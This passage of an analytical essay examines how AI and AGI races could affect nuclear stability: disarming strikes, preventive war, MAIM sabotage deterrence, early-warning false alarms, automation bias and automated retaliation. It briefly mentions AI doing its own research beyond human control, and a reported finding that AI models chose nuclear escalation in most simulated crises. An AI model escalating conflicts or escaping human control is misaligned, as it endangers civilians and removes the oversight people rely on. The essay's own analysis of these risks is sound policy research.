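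But no system is completely isolated. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached a plant that had no internet connection. Orders also have to reach submarines and mobile launchers, usually by radio. And the United States is replacing analogue equipment with digital systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that the new systems will be faster and more resilient but will also bring new vulnerabilities. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams warns that many of the people who run nuclear forces do not understand advanced AI or know where it might create weaknesses. She wants every nuclear state to carry out regular independent reviews.

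Even a successful hack would probably only delay retaliation. Fearon expects the victim to recover unless the attacker also destroys the victim's weapons or overthrows its government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if Soviet leaders were dead.

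The attacker would also have to rely on malware it had never tested on the real network. Testing it there could reveal the plan, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon thinks that if both sides feared hidden flaws in their own systems, they might become slightly less willing to start any complicated military operation. That benefit would disappear if one side could use AI to secure its own networks while disabling its rival's.

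### Would a government take the risk?

Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president might not believe it. Acting on it would mean firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of a claim nobody could fully check. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

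Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken such reluctance. If missiles landed within a few metres of their targets, much smaller warheads could destroy silos, and he estimates that the attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But a smaller warhead leaves less room for error, so an attacker trying to spare civilians would find it harder to destroy every silo. His estimate also covers only deaths from the attack itself, and retaliation that reached a large city could kill far more people.

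Pimpale suggests that a country could build its new weapons openly and use the threat of a first strike to make its rival give in without a fight. This would avoid the need for surprise, but it would also show the rival what to counter. If the threat failed, the stronger country would still have to decide whether to attack without being sure of success.

Goldstein and Salib point out that an AGI superpower could fight more wars even if its rivals kept their nuclear weapons. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten to risk its own cities over Ukraine. A country with far better conventional forces might win many such wars. They think this could make war more common without making all-out nuclear war much more likely, as long as the superpower did not invade other nuclear states.

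### How fear of a first strike could cause a war

The political scientist Karl Mueller warns in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first. Suppose that in a crisis a government rates the harm it would suffer from striking first at 600, because its rival would retaliate. If the rival struck first and the government's own forces survived, the harm would be 620. The government would then do better to strike first only if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 97 per cent. Now suppose a rival's boast about AI convinces the government that an enemy attack would destroy its forces and end its independence, a harm it rates at 1,000. The threshold for striking first would fall to 60 per cent, even if the boast was false.

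Secrecy makes such fears hard to calm. Inspectors could not easily confirm, for example, that a rival had no new software for analysing satellite images. Governments may therefore prepare for the worst, and some of their precautions would create new dangers.

| Precaution | How it protects retaliation | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | The attacker has more to destroy | An arms race |
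| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a war |
| Letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch | Killing the leader does not prevent retaliation | A commander could launch without good reason |
| Automatic retaliation | It works even if all the leaders are dead | A malfunction could start a war |
| Faster mobile launchers | They are harder to follow | More accidents with nuclear weapons |
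| Less radio contact | The enemy has fewer signals to intercept | Commanders may miss an order or a correction |

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state towards launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib expect that some states might spread launch authority more widely or build new systems like Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 paper on automated nuclear systems, describes a group of strategists who favour automatic retaliation because it could convince an attacker that a first strike would fail. They may be right about deterrence, but the system would also have to work without error for as long as nobody attacked.

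Decoys, quieter submarines and better-protected communications are less risky precautions, because they make a first strike harder without making a mistaken launch more likely. A country that trusted its forces to survive an attack would have less need to fire quickly. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and that confidence would make it easier for them to do so.

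Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading country would sign, because it would give up an advantage and its rival would not. But a threatened rival could build more weapons, put its forces on higher alert or attack the leader's AI projects, so the leader could also gain from restraint. As an easier first step, Lalwani recommends that governments be careful about claiming that the first country to build advanced AI will have a wonder weapon.

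## Could the race to build AGI start a war?

A country that expects a rival's AGI to leave it helpless has a reason to attack before the AGI is ready. That reason has to be very strong if the rival has nuclear weapons, because the attacker would be risking its own cities. A limited attack, such as sabotage of a data centre, is easier to imagine, and it could grow into a larger war. Researchers disagree about whether openly threatening such sabotage would make the race safer, and about whether the United States and China are racing at all.

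### Why a country might attack before AGI arrives

In the earlier example of a province worth 100, A would win with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 10, so B can expect 30 from fighting today. Suppose A is about to build AGI, which would raise its chance of winning to 0.95. War would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 to A. A would rather fight than accept less than that, so B could get at most 15. A would promise B 40 in return for being left alone while it finished the AGI. But once the AGI worked, nothing would stop A from cutting that share to 15 or less, so B does better by attacking now.

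If nuclear weapons raise the damage from war to 200 for each side, fighting today is worth −160 to B, so B would attack only if it feared a defeat nearly as bad as nuclear war. If B rates losing its independence at −400, it would attack if it thought A's AGI had more than a 40 per cent chance of causing this, and otherwise wait.

B might also think it could stop the AGI with a limited strike and that A would not retaliate. Suppose B now has 40 of the province and expects to keep 15 once A has AGI. A strike that was sure to stop the AGI would let B keep its 40, but it might also lead to nuclear war. B would do better to strike if it put the chance of nuclear war below 12.5 per cent. On these numbers, a government could accept a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war to avoid a loss much smaller than the loss of its independence.

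Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AGI would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The point about science fiction also looks weaker now that an American president proclaims, in a line they quote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

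They cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) for the claim that war over harmless-looking work is unlikely. Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, cites the same paper on a different danger, that a state that already had AGI might attack others to keep its monopoly. In a 2025 article, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues describe six ways AI could cause the next big war, but state in the title that it probably won't.

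### Cotton-Barratt on the two ways peace could fail

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two dangers in a period when AI automates scientific research and military technology changes very quickly. In "fundamental instability", there is no peaceful arrangement that every side would prefer to war. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders don't find it or don't trust it.

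In the province example, when war costs 10, A can make no believable promise that B would prefer to fighting, so the situation is fundamentally unstable. When war costs 200, almost any settlement is better than war for both sides, and they would fight only if one of them misjudged the situation or feared something much worse than losing the province. So if Fearon is right that nuclear powers will remain able to destroy one another's cities, failure to navigate is the main danger between them. But if AGI could take away a rival's second-strike capability, there might be no peaceful equilibrium.

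Cotton-Barratt sees several reasons why leaders might fail to avoid war. They would have to make decisions about technology they barely understood, with no similar cases to learn from. Each state would have more secrets about its weapons and research. A state with a new military advantage might be unable to prove it with a small demonstration, because that would help its rivals respond. Leaders might also hold out for terms they wrongly believed were fair, or refuse any deal that limited their country's sovereignty. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without human supporters would have less reason to avoid an unpopular war.

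He thinks this second danger is the easier one to reduce. Good analysis could help leaders see that they have better options than war, and early agreements could commit countries to sharing the power that comes from AI. He specifies power because many governments would not accept wealth instead. AI could eventually help with negotiation and arms inspections, but he expects the danger to rise before these tools are good enough and leaders trust them. He would welcome a lasting slowdown in AI but doubts that anyone knows how to achieve one. A temporary pause could backfire if some states carried on in secret or if progress was even more abrupt afterwards.

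Cotton-Barratt also suggests a rough way to think about the stakes. Suppose AI is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. Starting from the 0.24 per cent a year implied by the 2024 expert survey, the risk would become either 0.024 or 2.4 per cent, which averages about 1.2 per cent. The two changes may not be equally likely, but the average risk still rises unless the tenfold cut is at least ten times as likely as the tenfold increase.

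### Brundage's case against unbridled competition

Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies stating that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had once held back some new models for many months, but by then they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that practice had made testing quicker, but he doesn't think this explains the whole change, because models were still reaching the public with faults that developers knew about or could easily have found.

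He fears two kinds of war as a result. A "flash war" would begin when automated systems on opposing sides reacted to each other faster than people could intervene, much as happened in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The other kind would begin with an attack to stop a rival from gaining an intolerable advantage. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to talk to each other. But Brundage points out that a company's lead in AI can change within weeks, and he thinks the military balance could shift almost as fast. A government might then feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

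That comparison probably overstates how fast military power can change. Even Pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to need years to prepare a disarming strike. But leaders would act on their beliefs about the military balance, which could change much faster than the balance itself.

Brundage wants governments to agree on minimum standards for safety and security, check that everyone follows them, and reward those who do, for example with access to advanced chips. If a state's violations posed a clear and imminent threat, a coalition of compliant states could threaten it with military action. Brundage sees an important difference between this and an ordinary preventive attack, because the target would have broken a well-defined rule. But this difference would reassure the target only if it had accepted the rule. China might see little difference if the United States and its allies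 wrote the standards themselves.

### Using sabotage as a deterrent

A much-debated plan would use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They expect that rivals would sabotage a country seeking to dominate others through superintelligence, and they think this threat could deter it from trying.

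*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country that was alone in having superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and that no promise to use it peacefully would satisfy rivals such as Russia. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project, and they could, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip industry depends on fragile supply chains. Since states will want to use sabotage anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja propose making it more predictable. Governments would explain what they would not tolerate, begin with mild interference before trying anything more destructive, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked. Over time, agreed inspections could replace much of the spying.

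The clearest line that states should not cross would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. This could turn a small lead into a huge one and could leave people unable to control the result.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because it threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States, China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran didn't have. Sabotage might also push AI projects into hiding.

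Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect the race for superintelligence to be dangerous but doubt that MAIM is the answer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Wildeford and Delaney question whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, since American and Chinese AI is probably only months apart. They reply that recursion could quickly widen such a gap. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries instead that recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years. MAIM therefore depends on recursion being fast enough to frighten other countries but slow enough for them to interrupt.

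Rivals would also have to recognise recursion when it began. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. The change from much human involvement to none could be gradual and hard to see from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no country seems eager to test how devastating the attack would have to be. However, everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas only spies or inspectors could tell whether people were still taking part in a company's research.

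Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined country. They point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and trying to build it costs 10. If the project has a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, trying is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it cut the chance of success below 10 per cent. Otherwise rivals would need to add another punishment or offer something in return for restraint, such as proof that they were holding back too.

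Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state it fails to deter. Such a state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky research methods. Rehman and colleagues also fear that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, and they are right that spies will prepare sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

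### Mueller's three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller describes three strategies a country could use to discourage others from attacking its AI projects. Governments would probably combine them.

| Strategy | How it discourages attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Stronger defences, hidden sites and spare capacity make success unlikely. The defender might also damage the attacker's forces first. | Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for a weak point. Striking first could start a major war. |
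| Threaten and respond | Retaliation would make an attack too costly. | The threat is more believable against a missile attack than against small or anonymous sabotage. |
| Reassure and reward | Openness, shared technology or accepted vulnerability makes peace more attractive. | Rivals may doubt the promises, and shared technology may strengthen them. |

The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter an attack, because a country losing the race might be glad to sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its rival's better ones. The strategies can also conflict, since a country cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

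MAIM relies partly on AI projects being vulnerable to attack, but Mueller and some of his RAND colleagues put more emphasis on protecting them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, an idea taken from measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

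In the province example, B would accept up to a 12.5 per cent risk of nuclear war for a strike that was sure to stop A's AGI. If the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, B would accept no more than about 6.7 per cent, and at a 10 per cent chance, no more than about 1.4 per cent. By making its AGI project more resilient, A would therefore make an attack much less tempting without threatening anyone.

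Resilience would not deter B if B were sure that A's AGI would end its independence. If B rates that outcome at −400, even a 10 per cent chance of preventing it is worth the risk of a nuclear war that B rates at −160. Resilience works best when the losing side thinks it can live with defeat. For a more desperate government, resilience could even remove the alternatives to war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

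Some of Mueller's advice makes sense whichever view is right. He wants governments to get better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, and to stop exaggerating what AGI could do for their armed forces. He is fairly optimistic, because deterrence usually works and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. But he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare.

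### Taiwan's chip industry

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Nvidia and other American companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so China could slow American AI by blockading the island, without attacking American soil. Chinese leaders might hope that the United States would not risk its cities over a blockade, but American leaders would have another reason to fight for the island.

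A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if AI had nothing to do with how the war began.

The chips may also encourage restraint, because a war could easily stop their production for everyone. But this matters less to China as it becomes able to make more of its own chips, which Brundage thinks may happen over time. On the experts' median estimates in the 2024 survey, if the AI race raised the chance of a Chinese invasion from 25 to 35 per cent, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise from 5 to about 5.9 per cent.

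### Are the United States and China racing?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing if the goal of reaching AGI first is the main driver of its AI policy. They use scores to describe how the choice looks to people who favour a race. Two countries each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Only the ranking of the scores matters, not their exact values.

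The choice changes if racing could start a war. Suppose war is worth −20 to each country and can break out if either races. Once the chance of war is above about 4 per cent, a country does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. If the rival is racing anyway, it still does better to race. Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a false belief that the other is racing could start a real race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense if a rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unjustified and that each country can influence what the other does.

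American leaders often talk as if a race were under way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Donald Trump's 2025 plan for AI was titled *Winning the Race*, and he said at the September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping that the United States would not slow down. Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on the sale of powerful chips, and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. It probably would not have done that if it were convinced that the first country to build AGI would rule the world.

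There is less evidence that China is racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that, at least in public, China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also did not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in less regulation. But China could have a secret programme, and a lack of public evidence would not reassure an American government that already suspected one.

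Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, China would want to spy on American companies, and attacking them would be counterproductive, so preventive war would be less likely. The strategy would work only if the United States could not use its lead to shut China out.

Some Americans want to race because AI is dangerous. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war as it fell behind. They would rather the United States shared its AI safety research with China, since neither country would gain if the other lost control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet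 Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

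## Does AI make a mistaken nuclear launch more or less likely?

AI could make false alarms of a nuclear attack rarer, but it could also make people more likely to believe the false alarms that remain. Data from real warning systems are mostly secret, so the evidence comes from simple arithmetic, experiments, and mistakes in conventional war. Forecasters in the 2024 survey also disagreed about how large the risk is to begin with.

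### How a warning reaches a leader

US infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the readings, judge whether the attack is real and pass their assessment to senior commanders, who brief the president. If the president orders a launch, the order goes to crews in silos, submarines and bombers. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer puts the time for checking an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

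AI could do part of the work at almost every stage while humans still make the final decision. Lin (2025) notes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* that different tasks call for different kinds of AI, and that adding AI does not in itself make any task safer or more dangerous.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty when a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He could not prove the alarm was false, but he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He decided the computer was wrong and did not report the warning as an attack. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, think that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had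 reported an attack.

Petrov relied on his expectations of how a war would begin and on his distrust of his equipment. Programmers could teach an AI to doubt a warning of a five-missile attack, but only if they had thought of that case beforehand.

### Why most alarms would still be false

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, or about 0.04 per cent a year. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In ten million days there would be about ten real attacks, nearly all detected, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 0.1 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

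If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, there would be 100 in the same ten million days, and about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. That is a large improvement, but a leader who launched in response to an alarm would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. Detecting every attack instead of 99 per cent would barely change those odds, because false alarms would still greatly outnumber attacks.

The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off:

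| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, with a false alarm one day in 1,000 | Alarm is real, with a false alarm one day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000,000 (ordinary day) | 0.1% | 9% |
| One in 10,000 (tense period) | 9% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 (severe crisis) | 50% | 99% |

The bottom row assumes that the system makes no more mistakes in a crisis than in peacetime, which may be wrong. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a major obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces move in unusual ways, and there is no record of a nuclear war from which an AI could learn what a real attack looks like. If unfamiliar data caused the improved system to make mistakes on one day in a thousand again, officers might be 99 per cent sure of an alarm that had only an even chance of being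 real.

Trust could also cancel out the benefit on ordinary days. The older system would give about 11 false alarms in 30 years, and the improved one roughly one every 270 years. If leaders would launch in response to one false alarm in a thousand with either system, the improvement would cut the risk of a mistaken launch a hundredfold. If they trusted the new system enough to launch in response to one in ten, the risk would be the same as before. So better filtering helps unless trust grows as fast as accuracy does. But officers using the improved system would probably never have seen a false alarm, so they wouldn't have learned to recognize one by dismissing several.

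### Better checks and more time

Researchers who favour AI in early warning expect it to reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms, because in a few minutes it can process far more data than people can. Schwartz and Horowitz also mention proposals to use AI to search a country's own command system for weaknesses. Missing fewer attacks could also help prevent mistaken launches, since a government that trusts its sensors has less reason to assume the worst when they show nothing.

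Independent checks would improve a warning much more than small gains in one sensor would. Suppose the original system raises an alarm on an ordinary day, when the chance that such an alarm is real is 0.1 per cent. If a separate radar that confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but only 1 per cent of false alarms agrees, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. If a third, equally good source agrees, it rises to about 91 per cent. AI could make such comparisons quickly. But if one AI interpreted all three sources, a single flaw could make them agree, and the extra confirmations would be much weaker evidence than they seemed.

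AI could also give leaders more time. If officers need five of the fifteen minutes available to assess a warning, an AI that took one minute would leave the president fourteen minutes instead of ten. But hypersonic gliders could cancel this gain. Singer warns that these weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to steer around defences, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. Sensors may detect gliders later than ordinary long-range missiles, although gliders are not much faster. That danger is greatest for a country that relies on ground radar, because satellites can see the exhaust of the rocket that launches a glider.

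Speed matters because people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Singer points out that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis and dropped them after days of argument. Fast conventional fighting could put leaders under time pressure even before any missile warning arrived.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer without checking it enough. In Petrov's position, an officer with this bias might have passed on the alarm. Another example from the time is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators gave it mainly data that fitted their existing belief in American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher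 readiness during a NATO exercise. A more capable AI could also produce biased results if its users chose its data in this way.

A more recent mistake nearly led to a military confrontation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine the ship's cargo, and it combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

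Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely and called off the operation. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source thought the report had "almost started a war", though that is hard for outsiders to judge. People were involved at every stage and eventually caught the error, but the report's standard format had hidden where its claim came from, so officials initially had no special reason to doubt it.

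AI-assisted targeting in the same war is weaker evidence of over-reliance. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, by Singer's count. Anthropic's Claude, paired with a military system called Maven, had become a daily tool across most of the US armed forces, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. The American attacks reportedly killed 1,000 civilians in the first few days.

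A source familiar with military policy said that the use of AI in targeting was growing but that there was no real guidance on how human involvement would prevent civilian deaths. Officials also said the US government had no single standard for checking information produced by AI, Hindustan Times reports.

The pace of the strikes is a better reason to worry that people trusted AI too much than the civilian deaths are, since human planners can make deadly mistakes without it. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is about one every four minutes. If ten teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 40 minutes per target, including any time spent checking whether the records on a building were still correct. At that pace, a person can approve every strike without having time to examine the evidence thoroughly.

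Nuclear planning is different because most targets are large and chosen in advance. A president responding to a warning would have one decision to make, and everyone involved would know how much depended on it, which should encourage more care than a routine strike receives. But the president would have no more time than those teams and would probably know less about how the software worked.

### Overload, numbing and fakes

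Accurate information can also lead to bad decisions. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Herbert Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can produce warnings and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official thinks the movement may be preparation for something worse.

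They are especially concerned about psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They cite an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths of American troops. When participants expected the strike to kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent when they expected it to kill two million.

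When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The larger strike apparently made the smaller one look moderate. An AI that quickly drew up a long list of nuclear options might have the same effect on a leader, even if every casualty estimate was correct.

The participants were not leaders, had no AI advising them, and were considering a deliberate attack on a country without nuclear weapons. So the experiment is weak evidence about how much AI would worsen a real nuclear crisis, though it is good evidence that accurate numbers don't ensure good judgement. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, whatever advice they get from machines.

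Fakes are a more direct danger. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another fake made people believe that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. In a Foreign Affairs essay summarised by Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher fears that a similar fake could convince a nuclear state's leader that an enemy was about to strike first. She notes that Donald Trump sometimes reposts such fakes on social media.

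A fake video could change how a leader interprets a sensor's alarm. If it convinced the leader that the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand instead of one in a million, an ordinary false alarm would seem to have a 50 per cent chance of being real instead of 0.1 per cent. However, the video could not set off an infrared sensor, and intelligence agencies would have other ways to check it.

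### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Dead Hand, the Soviet system for retaliating if the country's leaders were dead, was only partly automated. Once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leaders still worked. If it didn't, the system gave a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

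Dead Hand left the last step to a human officer in a bunker. It also waited for a nuclear explosion, which is much harder to detect by mistake than an incoming missile. Such a system might make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less need to fire on a doubtful warning. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could look just like an attack, and the officer might have no way to tell the difference.

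### Do automated threats work?

A state could also automate its weapons to frighten other states into backing down. A leader might not carry out a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war, but a computer would, unless its programmers had designed it to factor in the consequences.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Russia threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. They ran two studies of the public, with 800 and about 1,060 people, and a third with 117 members of parliament (MPs).

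| Measure | Group | Effect of automating the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | Public, first study | 12.3 points higher |
| Estimated chance that Russia would launch by mistake | Public, first study | Over 13 points higher |
| Estimated chance that Russia would launch if NATO intervened | MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
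| Support for using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat | MPs | About 9 points lower |

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a 2026 article about the research, Schwartz and Horowitz also say that automation made the public over 13 points more likely to believe Russia would launch if NATO intervened. The MPs' results are more puzzling, since automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their own estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

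The effect was modest. Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and most did not change their minds. The second public study left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The threat was also easier to believe in the experiment than it would be in reality, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could gain by bluffing and would have to convince its rivals without showing them the software, so many would doubt its claim. Schwartz and Horowitz still think that even a modest chance that the system was real could make some rivals more cautious.

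The state making the threat would run a large risk itself. If its sensors wrongly detected a NATO attack on one day in a thousand, a system left on for 30 days would have a 3 per cent chance of launching by mistake. Over a year the chance would be about 31 per cent. If better AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, these figures would fall to about 0.03 and 0.4 per cent, and a desperate government might then make a threat that it would have rejected as too risky with older technology.

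### Would a government give up the decision?

Singer thinks no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. An enemy could try to trick the system with false data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. His main argument is political. Elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would be outraged if they did. Dictators are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned using AI for nuclear decisions.

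New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* agrees that fully autonomous nuclear weapons are not very likely. It calls the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "low-hanging fruit" because leaders already had little interest in giving up control over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect most leaders to keep that control, with exceptions where a state fears a strike on its leadership, expects a very fast conventional defeat or is already losing a war. Dead Hand is a reason to take these exceptions seriously, because a highly centralised dictatorship built it.

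If Singer is right, we can learn little about who will order a real launch from experiments in which AI models choose nuclear strikes in simulated crises. The models could still matter as advisers. Singer doubts that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but that judgement would already depend on what AI had selected and summarised. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says AI is starting to creep into nuclear command, control and early-warning systems.

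### What governments have promised

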